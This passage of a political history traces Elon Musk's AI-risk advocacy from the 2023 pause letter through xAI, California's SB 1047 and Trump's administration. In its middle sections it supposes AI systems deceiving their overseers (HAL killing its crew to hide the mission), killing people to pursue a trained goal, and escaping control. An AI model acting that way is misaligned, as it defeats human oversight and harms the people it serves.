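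Others suspected Musk of wanting to hold back OpenAI while he caught up. Tegmark found this "quite hilarious", and said that Musk had not helped draft the letter and that it was not about one company. He was probably right about the letter, but the suspicion about Musk was reasonable. A six-month halt on systems beyond GPT-4 would have helped a newcomer with nothing close to it, and Musk had incorporated a company called X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, almost two weeks before the date on the letter. By April the press was reporting that he had bought thousands of the processors used to train AI.

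But Musk had been giving the same warning for nearly nine years and could have wanted a pause for both reasons. His motive also has no bearing on whether the letter was right, and Bengio and Russell had no rival product to protect.

Other critics thought FLI's policies would help the leading companies. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Bordelon that licences for AI development and limits on open-source models could make it harder for start-ups to compete. FLI's spokesman rejected this and said the group's lobbying was tiny compared with the industry's campaign against regulation. FLI could be right about only one of its policies, since a temporary pause and a permanent licensing system could have opposite effects.

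The letter also drew practical objections. Margaret Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. FLI suggested measuring the total computation used to train a system, which is a workable rule but wasn't in the letter. Others feared that other countries would catch up during a pause. FLI replied that six months was too short for that, but it also admitted that putting the safeguards in place would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". If the pause had to last until the safeguards were ready, other countries would have had more than six months to catch up.

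Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the danger since the early 2000s, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too little and wanted an indefinite worldwide halt. Musk himself correctly predicted that the leading developers would ignore the letter.

### The "woke AI" argument

In April 2023, less than three weeks after the letter appeared, Musk repeated the warning on Fox News in an interview with Tucker Carlson, then the network's most popular conservative host. He told Carlson that AI could destroy civilisation and that the government should regulate it, starting with an agency that would study the industry before proposing rules. The points were familiar, but FLI rarely reached this audience. Musk also said that OpenAI was "training the AI to lie".

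He had made that accusation before. In December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, he tweeted that the danger of training AI to be woke, "in other words, lie", was deadly. Musk tends to make the argument in fragments, but they fit together like this:

1. After the initial training of a chatbot, its developers reward some kinds of answer and discourage others, and the developers are mostly progressives.
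2. Where progressive norms conflict with the facts, the chatbot learns to say false things.
3. A system far more capable than people will pursue what it has learned to value much further than its developers intended.
4. If it has learned to value a social norm above the truth, it could harm or kill people for the sake of that norm.

Musk's remedy was a rival system. He told Carlson he might call it TruthGPT, and described it as a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that would try to understand the nature of the universe.

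The best example for his case came in February 2024, after Google's Gemini had started to produce pictures of people. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 got some who were Black or Asian, and those who asked for America's founding fathers got a racially mixed group. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people because image generators tend to draw white men when asked for, say, a chief executive, but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The company stopped Gemini from making images of people within days and apologised. Users then found that Gemini's text version would not agree to misgender the transgender celebrity Caitlyn Jenner even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, though Jenner said she would accept being misgendered in that case.

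Musk concluded that an AI told to pursue diversity above all else might kill people to achieve it. For example, a system told to equalize the numbers of men and women in powerful jobs could do so by killing some of the men.

Gemini is good evidence for the second step of the argument, because Google's adjustments made the system produce falsehoods for the reason Musk gave. It is much weaker evidence for the last step. Drawing a Black German soldier is a silly, obvious mistake, and the answer about Jenner came from a chatbot that had no control over nuclear weapons and no plan to do anything. Getting from those errors to killing people requires the third step, which has nothing to do with progressive politics.

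That third step comes from the basic extinction-risk argument. The system that kills men for the sake of diversity is the paper-clip machine with a different goal. The word "woke" identifies a group to blame without explaining any of the danger, because a system built to maximise profit, patriotism or church attendance could go wrong in the same way.

The two arguments also differ on whether developers can control a system's goals. According to the basic argument, nobody has a reliable way to give a very capable system the goals people want. In Musk's version, developers can instil goals well enough, but progressives have chosen bad ones. A company with better values could solve that problem. If nobody can instil goals reliably, though, Musk's company would be no more able to build a truth-seeking system than Google would be to build a fair one.

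Still, his worry about lying has some merit. People can't supervise a system that hides what it knows, so developers have good reason not to reward falsehoods of any political kind. Musk often illustrates this with HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is ordered both to take the crew to their destination and to conceal the trip's purpose, and resolves the conflict by killing them. This is a better example than the diversity one because the harm comes from the deception.

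### Whether an AI that seeks the truth would protect people

If developers could build an AI whose main goal was to learn the truth, it would have accurate beliefs about people, including about how much they want to live. But it could know this without caring whether they lived, just as a burglar can study a family's habits closely without caring about the family. In *Superintelligence*, which Musk had recommended in 2014, Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a system wouldn't become kind just by becoming well informed.

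Musk told Carlson that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. He compared this to the way people treat chimpanzees, saying that humans could hunt them all down but are glad they exist and try to protect their habitats. In July 2023 he added that humanity is much more interesting than its absence.

This gives the AI a reason to keep some people, but leaves open how many and under what conditions. A scientist fascinated by mice may breed them in cages and dissect them, and an AI that wanted to understand human suffering might make people suffer to see what happened. It could also decide that it had learned enough about people, or that their land and energy would be more useful for telescopes. The chimpanzee comparison doesn't help Musk much, because chimpanzees are endangered, people have experimented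 on them, and they have no say in what happens to their forests. Even if everything went as he hoped, humans would have permanently lost control to a machine, which is one of the outcomes he has spent years warning about.

The argument also depends on the word "interesting", because truth-seeking alone would not lead an AI to prefer a living planet to a dead one. There are as many truths about one as about the other, so someone would have to give the AI that preference.

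In July 2023, Musk argued against developers giving an AI moral values directly. He said a system with an explicit morality might flip to the opposite, and compared this to Luigi and Waluigi, a video-game hero and his villainous double. A system has to represent cruelty in order to avoid it, so a fault or a clever user might make it cruel. This concern is real, but it also applies to a system trained to care about truth, which could become a very good liar. Musk claimed only that his own plan was the best he could come up with for AI safety.

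### xAI

Musk announced xAI on 12 July 2023, less than four months after the pause letter. Its stated purpose was to understand the true nature of the universe. He had recruited 11 men, several from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google. Two days later, in a public audio discussion on Twitter, he said he would pause the development of digital superintelligence if he could, but that didn't seem realistic, so he would build one and hope to do it well. He had told Carlson that he was starting late and wanted to offer a third option besides OpenAI and Google.

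This was also the reasoning behind OpenAI in 2015, when the rival was Google, and it was open to the same objection about speeding up the race. Musk should also have been less confident in it after OpenAI, which he had founded to be the safe laboratory and which, by his own account, had gone bad.

Musk didn't break the terms of the letter. FLI had asked for a halt on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and when xAI released its first chatbot, Grok, in November 2023, the company ranked the underlying model below GPT-4. But few people would have remembered this. They saw that he had called for a pause and was hiring engineers by the summer, and those who already suspected him of competitive motives could now point to xAI.

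xAI's safety adviser was Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. He was a serious choice. FLI had cited his research in the letter, and unlike the four critics he defended it, telling Reuters that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences. In May 2023 his centre had published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Musk was not among the signatories when it came out, and it would have been hard to dismiss as his campaign.

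Hendrycks took a one-dollar salary and no shares from xAI to avoid a conflict of interest. This protected his independence, but as an adviser he had no power over what xAI built, and the company could ignore him. Grok's later failures raised the question of how much anyone there had listened.

### The Senate forum and Bletchley Park

Politicians of both parties still wanted to hear from Musk. On 13 September 2023 the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, hosted a closed meeting on AI with two Republican senators and another Democrat. More than 60 senators heard from union leaders, civil rights advocates and technology executives, including Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Schumer asked everyone at the table whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands. Musk said afterwards that the industry needed a referee, and that the chance of AI killing everyone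 was low but above zero.

Senators from both parties objected to the event. Elizabeth Warren, a left-wing Democrat who had quarrelled with Musk over taxes, complained that billionaires were lobbying Congress behind closed doors. Josh Hawley, a right-wing populist from Missouri, stayed away and said the Senate was asking monopolists how to help them make more money. Their complaints were nearly the same, and concerned wealth and secrecy rather than Musk's party.

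Bordelon reports that FLI's Tegmark spoke at another of the Senate's AI forums that autumn, and that four groups funded by FLI were advising the Biden administration's new AI Safety Institute. Musk's past donations to FLI evidently hadn't made its allies unwelcome to a Democratic government, about seventeen months after he left the party.

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, Britain's Conservative prime minister, hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Vice-President Kamala Harris attended for the United States and a vice-minister for China. Both governments joined more than 25 others in declaring that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Musk also attended, told reporters that AI was one of the biggest threats to humanity and again called for a referee. The next evening Sunak interviewed him on stage in London.

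In a speech at the American embassy, Harris acknowledged that AI might help people make biological weapons or carry out vast cyberattacks, but she wanted "existential" to have a wider meaning. If a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health plan, she asked, isn't that existential for him? The letter's critics had made a similar argument in March. A Democrat who took her cue from Harris would have seen extinction as one worry among several, for reasons unrelated to Musk's politics.

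Relations between Musk and the White House got much worse two weeks later. On 15 November he replied to a post on X (formerly Twitter) that accused Jewish communities of promoting hatred of white people. He called it "the actual truth". The White House condemned him for spreading "antisemitic and racist hate", and several large companies stopped advertising on X. Musk later said the reply might have been the worst and dumbest thing he had ever posted.

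## 2024: Support for California's SB 1047 and for Donald Trump

### Two endorsements in one summer

Musk endorsed Donald Trump for president on 13 July 2024, within an hour of a gunman's attempt to kill Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. On 26 August, he wrote on X that California "should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill". Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, which would have required safety testing and safeguards for the largest AI models.

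Musk's endorsements of Trump and SB 1047 conflicted on AI policy, because Trump's party wanted to repeal an executive order that the bill was meant to extend. President Biden had signed the order in October 2023. Among other things, it made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, complaining that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Wiener said that SB 1047 "builds on President Biden's executive order" (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*).

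A person could consistently support both SB 1047 and Trump. Hetzner pointed out that the next president could easily undo an executive order, but a state law would survive a change of president. A Trump supporter who worried about AI might have wanted SB 1047 as insurance. Musk didn't give that reason. He wrote that supporting the bill was "a tough call" that would upset some people, and that he had advocated AI regulation "for over 20 years", though his well-known public warnings go back only to 2014.

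### What the bill required

SB 1047 applied to very few models. The version that the California Legislature sent to the governor, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. A company that adapted someone else's covered model became responsible for the result only if it spent more than $10 million on the computing.

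The bill covered "critical harms", including mass deaths from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The part closest to AI extinction risk covered harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act by a person would be a crime. The bill did not make developers liable for information that anyone could easily find elsewhere, such as in a chemistry textbook.

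SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down and publish a safety plan. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent that. The developer could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, including cases where a model escaped or acted in ways no user had asked for.

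The bill would have let the attorney general sue violators. Fines for a first violation could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and fines for later violations 30 percent. Courts could also have awarded damages. The bill would have protected employees who reported dangers and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the rules.

Wiener revised the bill repeatedly, and FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists ten amended versions between March and August. According to Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, Anthropic influenced the last changes, which clarified that the state would not punish a company unless its model harmed the public. The final text was a little tougher than Brice describes, because it also allowed fines for an imminent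 threat to public safety. Musk endorsed this milder version of the bill, posting four days after the last amendment.

### Who supported it and who opposed it

Some of the bill's most prominent opponents were Democrats, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, Representative Ro Khanna and San Francisco mayor London Breed (Ghaffary, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*). They echoed the technology industry's concern that the bill would make California lose its lead in AI. Pelosi told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that the bill was "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed". Politico had reported that Wiener might one day run against her daughter to succeed her in Congress, but Pelosi denied that this had anything to do with her opposition.

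Pelosi was on the same side as the investor Marc Andreessen, who, like Musk, had endorsed Trump that July. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI both had registered lobbyists working on the bill. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener in a letter of 21 August that it supported federal regulation instead. Anthropic said that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh the costs" but neither formally supported nor opposed the final version.

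AI researchers were split too. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, supported the bill, while Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wrote that it would "essentially kill open source AI". LeCun worried that a company that publishes its model for anyone to download can't recall the copies. The final text partly addressed this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled. But a developer still had to consider what other people might do with a modified copy. If someone could cheaply strip the safeguards from one of Meta's models and use it to make a biological weapon, Meta might have been unable to publish that model.

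Party mattered more among legislators. Most Democrats who voted supported the bill and most Republicans who voted opposed it, even though the most famous Californian Democrats had also opposed it. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) records a vote of 48 to 16 in favour on 28 August. Voting records from Plural Policy, a site that tracks legislatures, list two of the 48, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, as Republicans. Nine Republicans and seven Democrats voted against the bill.

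Brice cites a September YouGov poll in which nearly 80 percent of voters nationally supported SB 1047. Few of them can have known much about a California bill beyond what the pollster told them, so the poll is better evidence that voters want AI safety rules in general than that they support this bill.

### Why Musk supported it

As with the pause letter, reporters doubted Musk's motives. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) noted that his AI work had continued, often with fewer safeguards than his rivals'. On this view, he might have backed the bill to burden those rivals.

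SB 1047 was badly suited to that purpose. Unlike a pause, it let the leading companies keep training bigger models if they took precautions, and xAI would have had to take the same ones. Musk had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis, and Hetzner expected the law to affect Musk personally. A company with few safeguards would have had to do more to comply, and tests and audits would have taken a bigger share of xAI's budget than of Google's.

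A grudge against OpenAI is a more plausible motive, but conviction explains Musk's position better. He may have enjoyed opposing OpenAI, which he was suing for the second time and which had come out against the bill five days before his post. But he had also asked state governors for AI regulation in 2017, when he was still OpenAI's co-chair and was not suing it.

The bill also didn't conflict with his complaints about "woke AI", because it dealt with mass casualties and enormous damage and wouldn't have stopped Grok from being rude. A conservative could reasonably want strict rules about nerve gas without wanting any about offensive jokes.

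### Whether his support changed anything

Musk's post came two days before the Assembly's vote and three days before the Senate's final one. The voting record collected by FastDemocracy shows no sign that the post won legislators over. In the spring, the bill passed three Senate committees unopposed and the full Senate by 32 to 1. In the Assembly's committees, the number of votes against it grew from zero in June to one in early July and three in mid-August. After Musk's post, 16 Assembly members voted against the bill, and the Senate then approved the amended version by 30 to 9.

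The growing opposition probably had little to do with Musk, because it began before he said anything and the industry was lobbying hard. He may have stopped it from growing faster. He may also have persuaded Waldron or Mathis, but nothing in the record suggests it. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* called the final Senate vote bipartisan, but the Senate had been far more united in May, before Musk got involved.

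Right-leaning news outlets treated the endorsement as a business story. Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill* explained the bill's main requirements accurately and quoted Musk's post. The Washington Times (2024) also reported his estimate of a 20 percent chance that AI could destroy humanity. Neither article mentioned his support for Trump or Wiener's party. A conservative who read either one learned that Musk favoured the bill and saw no partisan reason to dislike it. This was about the best source cue that supporters of AI regulation could have hoped for, but there is no sign that any conservative politician or commentator followed it.

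The episode is a weak test of whether Musk could win over the right. He wrote one lukewarm post in the last week of the session, about a bill in a state where Republicans had little power. A sustained campaign aimed at Republicans in Congress might have gone differently, but he didn't attempt one.

Wiener doesn't appear to have publicized Musk's support much either. In the remarks that reporters quoted that week, he defended the bill as "light-touch" and argued that innovation and safety "can go hand in hand". When Mayor Breed came out against the bill, he told Government Technology that they could disagree on this and work together on housing. He had good reason not to advertise Musk's support to the Democrats whose votes he needed. Musk wasn't friendly to him anyway. *Elon Musk on California’s Flagrant Sen. Scott Wiener* (Grimes, 2024) reported on 30 September that Musk had called him "an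 utter scumbag". The article was about a photograph of Wiener at a San Francisco street fair for the leather and kink communities, and had nothing to do with AI.

### The veto

Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said that a California-only law might well be justified. But he objected to regulating models by their size, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and the bill could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not the model was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

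The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, ridiculed the first objection in his newsletter thezvi, saying that Newsom claimed to be vetoing a safety bill because it didn't go far enough. Mowshowitz argued that if small models are also dangerous, that is a reason to pass a second law covering them.

Newsom's preference for regulating uses is more defensible. It makes sense for an algorithm that decides who gets a loan, because the software does no harm unless someone relies on it, but it makes much less sense for the danger Musk had been describing since 2014. A system able to out-plan the people in charge of it would be dangerous whatever its customers used it for, and perhaps before it had any. Like the critics of the pause letter, Newsom was thinking mainly about the harm people do with existing AI.

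Newsom didn't mention Musk. His stated reasons for the veto concerned the design of the bill and California's position in the industry (he noted that the state had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies). He turned to a group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li to work on new guardrails. Li had opposed SB 1047, and her start-up had raised $230 million. Industry pressure therefore looks like a much better explanation for the veto than a Democratic wish to spite Musk.

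### Musk's part in Trump's campaign

Musk put far more effort into electing Trump than into SB 1047. He gave more than $250 million to help Trump and other Republicans, according to federal filings, which made him one of the largest donors in American history. Much of it went to America PAC, a group he founded, which paid canvassers in swing states and gave away $1 million a day to registered voters who signed its petition. He also campaigned in person, speaking at a church in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, on 19 October.

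AI was a side issue in Musk's support for Trump. When he discussed it in an interview with Tucker Carlson that October, he repeated a familiar warning but directed it mainly at one competitor, OpenAI. He said he didn't trust the company or Sam Altman and didn't want someone untrustworthy to control the most powerful AI in the world.

The campaign made Musk's politics more visible. He had announced in a 2022 tweet that he would vote Republican, but plenty of people with no interest in politics could have missed it. By November 2024 he was one of the most conspicuous people in Trump's campaign. If his politics affected how Democrats hear his warnings about AI, the effect should be larger after the summer of 2024 than after the spring of 2022.

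### The hope that he would bring caution to the White House

After Trump won, several people who worried about AI saw Musk as their best chance of influencing him. Davies (2024) reports in *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race* that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute thought Musk's influence could lead to stronger safety standards. Tegmark said that losing control of highly capable AI would be like "walking right off a cliff". He had known Musk for about a decade, and Firstpost reports that he cited Musk's support for SB 1047 as evidence of his commitment, though Musk's post about the bill had done little to help it.

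Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit advocacy group, started a petition asking Trump to make Musk his special adviser on AI. The group said "there's no one better positioned" to guide the administration (Crowley, 2024, *Musk to be Trump's AI advisor?*). The organisers hoped for 10,000 signatures in a month.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #44* called Musk the most prominent AI safety advocate close to Trump and collected encouraging remarks from others around Trump. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Trump's choice for health secretary, wanted treaties to protect humanity from AI. Mike Waltz, the choice for national security adviser, wanted "some regulatory structure" before AI advanced much further. Carlson had said that if people agreed AI would be bad for them, they should "strangle it in its crib".

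A reader commented that the newsletter should have disclosed that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, was an adviser to xAI. The objection was fair, even though Hendrycks took only a token salary from the company, because readers deciding how far to trust a favourable account of Musk would have wanted to know about the connection.

The remarks were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's choice for director of national intelligence, had warned that countries might turn AI into a weapon, and compared this to the nuclear arms race. She added that such a race has no winners, but others who take AI just as seriously conclude that America should build it before China does. Trump's running mate, J. D. Vance, and Senator Ted Cruz were already hostile to the AI safety movement.

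The sceptics' best argument was that Musk himself was unpredictable. Axios' *Musk is AI policy's giant question mark* (2024) said he had two personas and nobody knew which one would be advising Trump. He had feared AI doomsday for at least a decade, but he also wanted to free AI from "woke" guardrails, and Trump's supporters counted on him as an ally in that fight.

Axios gave the example of the Department of Energy working with Anthropic to keep its chatbot, Claude, from helping anyone build a nuclear weapon, the kind of catastrophe Musk had warned about. But the work came under Biden's executive order, which Trump was about to revoke, and Axios thought such restrictions looked a lot like what Musk and others on the right called censorship.

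This overstates the conflict a little. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse questions about bombs and still let it answer questions about race or gender, and Musk had just endorsed a bill that made roughly that distinction. The difficulty was political, because Republicans had promised to repeal the whole order, and anyone who wanted to save the part about nuclear weapons would have had to persuade Trump to keep it.

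Musk had little reason to try, because as the owner of xAI he could expect to gain from lighter rules. Axios warned that conflicts of interest would compromise anything he did on AI policy, and Firstpost reported that experts feared he would shape the rules to suit his businesses. Tegmark could reply that Musk had supported SB 1047 although it covered xAI. But that endorsement had done him almost no harm, whereas he might have lost a great deal by opposing his new allies inside the government.

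His access also depended on Trump's goodwill. Trump had named him to help lead the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting effort, but the role gave him no formal responsibility for AI. Two weeks after the election, Axios wrote that Trump's favour was fickle and that Musk might already be overreaching.

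## 2025: Musk inside Trump's government and the populist right against him

Musk advised President Trump from the inauguration on 20 January 2025 until the end of May, and led the cost-cutting team called the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). He had earlier asked for an agency to oversee AI, a pause in training and a state law requiring safety tests. He still thought the danger was real, and on Joe Rogan's podcast at the end of February he put the chance of annihilation at 20 percent. But in government he did nothing in public to get the rules he had wanted, and DOGE's cuts threatened the main federal body that tested AI.

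### The repeal of Biden's order

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI along with about 70 others. The law firm Mintz (2025) considered the repeal partly symbolic, since agencies had already done much of the work the order assigned them. According to the Washington Examiner's *Biden AI legacy could present next test for Trump and Musk*, Trump had promised during the Republican primary to repeal much of Biden's AI record. That was before Musk endorsed him, so Musk probably did not cause the repeal.

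He did not publicly object either. Olson, in *Comment*, called him "conspicuously silent" on something he might once have fought. She argued that if he believed his own warnings, he would have advised Trump to keep a system that wasn't very onerous. She undersells the order by calling it a list of requests, since reporting was compulsory for the largest models. That makes his silence stranger, because the order was the closest thing the United States had to the oversight he wanted. He may have defended it in private, but there is no public evidence that he did.

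Three days later Trump signed a new order calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", as SiliconANGLE reported in *Trump signs new executive order on AI development, overturning Biden-era restrictions* (2025). This resembled Musk's complaint about "woke AI", but also the Republican platform. A photograph in Shivaram's *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies* (2025) shows the investor David Sacks, the White House AI "czar", speaking to Trump at the signing. Sacks had worked with Musk at PayPal. It is unknown whether Musk had any part in the order.

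### The AI Safety Institute

Biden had also created the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a small part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tested powerful models in cooperation with their makers. The institute survived the repeal. But in February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs. Fortune (2025) put the number at up to 500 of about 3,400 staff and wrote that the safety institute was "effectively done for".

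DOGE was targeting probationary employees, mostly recent hires, across the government. Axios (2025) explained that most of the institute's staff were probationary because the institute was new. The institute had also been working with OpenAI and Anthropic, both rivals of xAI, which raised concerns about Musk's conflict of interest, according to Fast Feed's *The National Institute of Standards and Technology Braces for Mass Firings*.

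The cuts turned out to be much smaller. In early March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, 42 of them in the offices that handle semiconductor subsidies, and Axios (2025) found that no technical staff were among them. The institute kept operating, though in June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". Musk's team had put it at risk with a blanket policy about new employees, and nobody has shown that he singled it out or tried to protect it.

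The change of name fitted the administration's new priorities. In February Vice-President Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Nobody from the institute's staff was invited. The summit was the third in a series that began at Bletchley Park, where Musk had called for a referee, but he doesn't appear to have answered Vance in public.

### The quarrel over Stargate

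Musk attacked Stargate, an AI project that Trump announced on 21 January. The venture, led by OpenAI and the Japanese investment company SoftBank, was supposed to spend $500 billion on American data centres. Musk wrote on X that the investors "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion, Fortune (2025) reported. Sam Altman replied, "Wrong, as you surely know", according to GZERO Media's *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley*.

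Musk had commented on Stargate, although Olson wrote that he had kept quiet about it too. But he had said nothing about its danger, which was her real point. Stargate would give OpenAI the computing power to go far beyond GPT-4, the limit in the pause letter Musk had signed. A safety objection would have been awkward for him because xAI was expanding its own data centre in Memphis.

Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Spar Over $100B AI Venture Hyped by Trump* (2025) described Musk's criticism of Stargate as an early rift within the White House, but Trump dismissed it. *President Trump shrugs off Elon Musk’s criticism of $500 billion Stargate plan* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quoted Trump as saying of Musk, "He hates one of the people" in the deal. Musk kept his government position, so he could evidently disagree with Trump about AI without losing it, at least when Trump could attribute the disagreement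 to a grudge.

### The ban on state AI laws, and the break with Trump

On 22 May the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main tax and spending bill. It contained a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models for ten years, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. The clause would have blocked enforcement of SB 1047, the California bill Musk had endorsed nine months earlier, if the state had enacted it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* reported that Sacks supported the ban as the "correct small government position".

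Musk attacked the bill but doesn't seem to have said anything about its AI clause. In his last days in government he said he was "disappointed" by the cost, according to PhoneArena's *Trump’s “One Big Beautiful Bill” could turn the US into an AI*, and in early June he called the bill a "disgusting abomination" because of what it would add to the national debt. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* places Musk in the same faction as Senator Ted Cruz, who strongly backed the clause, but quotes nothing from Musk about it. His position remains unknown. xAI stood to gain from the clause, but that doesn't show he favoured it, since he supported SB 1047 even though it would have cost xAI money.

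On 5 June the disagreement turned into a public fight. Musk claimed that Trump would have lost the election without him, and Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Field (2025) pointed out in *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban* that the disputed bill also contained the AI clause, but the two men were arguing about money. In July Musk announced a new party, the America Party, which came to nothing.

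The estrangement lasted about three and a half months. On 21 September Musk and Trump shook hands at the memorial service for the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and in November Musk attended a White House dinner for the Saudi crown prince. Musk had not broken with Trump over AI safety, and he does not appear to have asked for AI rules as a condition of reconciling.

Trump signed three more orders on AI on 23 July, while he and Musk were still at odds. One was meant to speed up the building of data centres and another to promote exports of American AI. The third, titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", required agencies to buy only language models that met standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Trump's examples of the problem match the Gemini failures of 2024, and Musk had been promising "truth-seeking" AI since 2023.

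There is no public evidence that Musk helped with the order, and by July he would have struggled to get Trump to listen. The complaint about woke AI was common enough on the right that Trump didn't need to get it from him. The order also omits Musk's claim that a woke AI might end up killing people, and treats political bias only as a defect in software that the government buys.

### The Republicans who fought the ban

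Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, had voted for the bill, but on 3 June she wrote on X that she "would have voted NO" if she had known about the AI clause, according to PolitiFact. She objected that the clause violated states' rights and that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, wrote to congressional leaders with 16 other governors. They supported Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but refused to give up their states' powers to protect citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, was worried about children and said the clause would undo a law Texas had just passed.

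Josh Hawley of Missouri was among the first senators to demand the clause's removal. Cruz tried to save it by offering Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee a five-year version with some exemptions. According to Woolf, that deal collapsed after Steve Bannon, Trump's former White House strategist, and others complained to Blackburn's office. She and the Democrat Maria Cantwell then proposed deleting the clause, and the Senate agreed 99 to 1.

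This exaggerates how united the senators were. Mark Beall, a lobbyist for AI safeguards, told Woolf that everyone had realised the ban lacked the votes, so its supporters had little reason to go on record for it. Trump revived the idea in December, when he signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The vote is good evidence that Republicans would support AI regulation, but much weaker evidence that they feared extinction, since most of the objections concerned children and states' rights. Still, the campaign mattered to groups that worried about extinction. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had petitioned for Musk to become Trump's AI adviser, was now praising Hawley instead.

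### The populist case against AI

By September, AI had become one of the main subjects at the National Conservatism Conference, or NatCon, an annual meeting in Washington. In earlier years, speakers had attacked technology companies mainly for censorship and their economic power, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways from the National Conservatism Conference* (2025).

Hawley gave the most developed version of the argument on 4 September. He began with transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. He quoted the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley thought the important words were "a few of us". He argued that a movement that wants to overcome common human limits ends up wanting to replace common people, whose labour and bodies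 it regards as obsolete. Because the American republic depends on the worth of the common man, he concluded, "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist".

He said smartphones and social media had moved power from the public to a few companies, and that AI would move much more. He also said self-driving vehicles would put 3.5 million truckers out of work "near instantly", followed by drivers for companies like Uber. He thought a man without work could not support a family or be independent, and therefore was not free.

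The part about Huxley is the weakest. Someone can want to cure ageing without despising truck drivers, and most engineers who work on AI have probably never read Huxley. The argument about jobs does not depend on him. But "near instantly" overstates the speed, since companies would take years to replace their trucks even if the software were perfect.

The danger Hawley describes also differs from AI extinction risk. He fears that a small elite will use AI to rule everyone else permanently, whereas the extinction argument is that the elite would lose control too. But some of his remedies would help with both. He wanted the government to inspect all the most advanced systems, and later that month he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to have the federal government test AI systems for risks including loss of control. When someone reposted the speech on the Effective Altruism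 Forum, a commenter thought Hawley might be less attentive to existential risk than most effective altruists, but valued his resistance to the industry's lobbyists.

Bannon came closer to the extinction argument. In February he had told Billot (2025) that his three red lines were China, AI and visas for foreign workers, and Billot judged that he saw AI as a greater threat than China. He worried that AI would take entry-level office jobs as well as manual ones, and that the richest people in America were in charge of it "with no controls". At NatCon he granted that AI might have tremendous benefits, but compared it to a bottomless pit, with "a downside that nobody understands". This argument rests on what people don't know, but it is a reasonable one for caution if the worst outcome can't be undone.

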